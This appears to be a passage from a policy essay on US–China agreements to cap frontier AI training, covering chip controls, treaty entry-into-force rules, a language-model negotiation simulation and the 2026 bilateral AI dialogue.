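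An import rule has little power over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would restrain American developers only if Washington chose to regulate them. It also does not work on a government willing to go without the chips, as Beijing has been with the H200. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that.

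He thinks his proposed joint frontier project for the United States and its allies would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or separate national projects. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the project's last phase. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 article in Lawfare, also starts with the United States and its allies. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries and use their control over chips to keep non-members from undercutting the rules.

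An allied group doesn't have to wait for China, because its members already cooperate and control most of the supply chain. But China has enough chips at home to pass 10^27 FLOP. If China stays out, the group can restrain its own members and most latecomers, but not China, the outsider closest to the frontier.

Leaving China out could also provoke it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive military advantage and on states acting rationally to survive. If China's leaders also expect that advantage, they have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that a race raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and that even a controlled superintelligence could undermine liberal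 democracy in the United States.

Their argument is a stronger objection to a joint frontier project than to O'Keefe's plan. China has less to fear from a group that regulates its own AI and stays below a limit, provided China can check that it does. Allies that hope to bring China into their agreement later should therefore let Chinese observers see some evidence of restraint from the start, though most of them would probably find this hard to accept.

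### How treaties decide when they have enough members

States rarely want to accept a limit before their rivals do. Treaties often solve this with an entry-into-force rule, which sets out who must ratify before anyone is bound. The rule is in effect a legal list of pivotal states, which may not match the states whose participation is actually needed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because eight of them, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the treaty's monitoring network has operated for years, so an AI agreement could also start tracking chips before its limits became binding.

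The Paris Agreement on climate change has no such list. To take effect, it needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it. China produced about 20% of emissions and the United States about 18%. The remaining countries produced about 62%, so the agreement could have taken effect even if neither had joined.

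A percentage rule can also make one state pivotal by accident. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, could take effect only if developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. After the United States, with 36%, refused, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

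The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named states, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and by any 40 others before it could take effect. It came into force in 1970. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992.

The table applies each rule to AI. The illustrative list of twelve consists of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Malaysia, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

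| Model for the rule | AI version | States that could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty | Twelve named states | Any of the twelve |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of computing power | United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, China and 40 others | United States and China |
| Middle-power proposal | 20% of world GDP and of population | None |

Requiring every state on a named list to ratify ensures that no important state is left out, but each added name makes the agreement more likely to fail. If each state has an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two states, 28% for twelve and about 1% for 44. Real decisions aren't independent, since American allies might all follow the United States, but any state on the list can still hold out for a better deal. A list also goes out of date. The set of states with reactors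 changed slowly, whereas a country with few AI chips can, within a year or two, acquire enough for a frontier training run.

A percentage rule adjusts more easily, but computing power is so concentrated that a 55% threshold would work very differently than it did in Paris. With its 72% share, the United States could bring the agreement into force with 54 small countries and without China. Because China has only about 10%, the threshold would have to be above 90% to make its participation necessary. If the drafters also counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, China's share would be about 14%, and a threshold just above 86% would be enough.

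The Non-Proliferation Treaty's formula suits mutual restraint best. It would give a veto only to the two states whose absence would certainly defeat the limit, and requiring a number of other states to join would add some legitimacy. The drafters could replace part of that number with a condition about supply, such as requiring South Korea to join. Scher and colleagues' draft has no article on entry into force, but its council needs only two members, so the agreement could presumably begin with just the United States and China.

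An entry rule applies only when a treaty first takes effect. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout. If an AI treaty also stayed in force after the United States left, its other members could remain bound by the limit while American companies trained whatever they liked. Scher and colleagues therefore require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. A government determined to leave would probably refuse. They mention stronger options, including switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. The treaty's survival would then depend on those third countries, even if they had no AI industry of their own.

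### A simulated negotiation

Researchers can simulate negotiations that they cannot trial with real governments. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models play governments and companies. One case study included 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, among them the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI labs from both countries, TSMC, Taiwan, India and the EU. Each model received a record of its actor's past behaviour, aims and red lines.

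Argument alone rarely changed the actors' positions. Over ten rounds of persuasion, they changed position in 1 of 370 moves when the model DeepSeek-V3 played them and in 13 of 390 when Qwen2.5-72B did. Their positions followed their interests more than their nationality. The American political actors wanted to expand the controls, while companies on both sides wanted to adjust them.

Le and colleagues then let the actors propose joint projects, which others could accept, reject or counter. In six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. The actors instead planned two rival supply chains, and the undecided states joined the American side. When the researchers told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Those deals included a category of less powerful chips that both sides could verify, cooperation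 on older chips, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. No actor traded away the most advanced technology in these deals.

The zero is weak evidence about what governments would do. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between zero and 37 to the instruction. The models were also responding to export controls designed to hurt one side, rather than a treaty that offered both sides something. Both models were trained on text up to about 2024, which probably included accounts of how countries reacted to the controls, so their responses may simply repeat those accounts.

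No one has shown that these simulated coalitions predict real ones. The benchmark tests whether the system can predict which laws pass, whom they affect and whether they help or harm each party. In predicting help or harm, a single model given all the actors together scored 0.77 out of 1. Separate models for each actor scored 0.65, rising only to 0.70 after three rounds of communication. In another case, models playing Nvidia and Microsoft each chose the other as a partner for an American research programme. Both companies did contribute to the programme, but separately.

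The simulated actors made deals only when instructed to, which also conflicts with the real record. In October 2025 the United States and China traded a pause in one export control for a pause in another, much like the simulated deals. The simulation may therefore be more useful for suggesting bargains than for judging whether anyone would accept them. For instance, the verifiable category of weaker chips would let China buy more chips while giving inspectors practice.

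### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI more than they were a year ago. After their summit in September 2026, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expects the two sides to use the incident channel and compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

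Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

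These steps resemble parts of the path Scher and colleagues lay out. Their first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders against certain uses of AI, and their second includes secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on important systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on a training limit start only in the third. Washington and Beijing have a channel for incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but they have not announced any reports or advance notices. No measure they have announced would stop a developer in either country from training a larger model.

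The American government currently rejects limits. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said the technology needs watching. After the September summit he told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News. That position alone almost rules out the draft treaty, since Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs at American sites. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

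Whether Washington could change its mind depends partly on what its leaders think winning would bring. Suppose a government values a world in which both countries stop at 3, winning the race alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and stopping while the other continues at 0. If it thinks its rival will stop with probability p, then

value of stopping = 3p

value of racing = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Stopping is better if p is above one half, so good inspections could be enough to persuade the government to stop. If it values winning at 4 instead, racing is worth 3p + 1, and no amount of trust makes stopping the better choice. It would then stop only if it faced penalties for racing or came to value winning less. Trump's remarks about protecting the American lead sound like the second case. Evidence that nobody, including the winner, could control a superintelligence would move a government towards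 the first case.

China's position is less clear. Rediff, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but this commits China to very little. A limit near today's frontier would also restrict the United States more at first, because American developers would have to stop at once while Chinese developers could continue until they reached it. Beijing could therefore support such a limit even if it didn't share the concern about safety. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to a site like Huawei's data centre at Horinger would be much better evidence that China was prepared to accept a limit.
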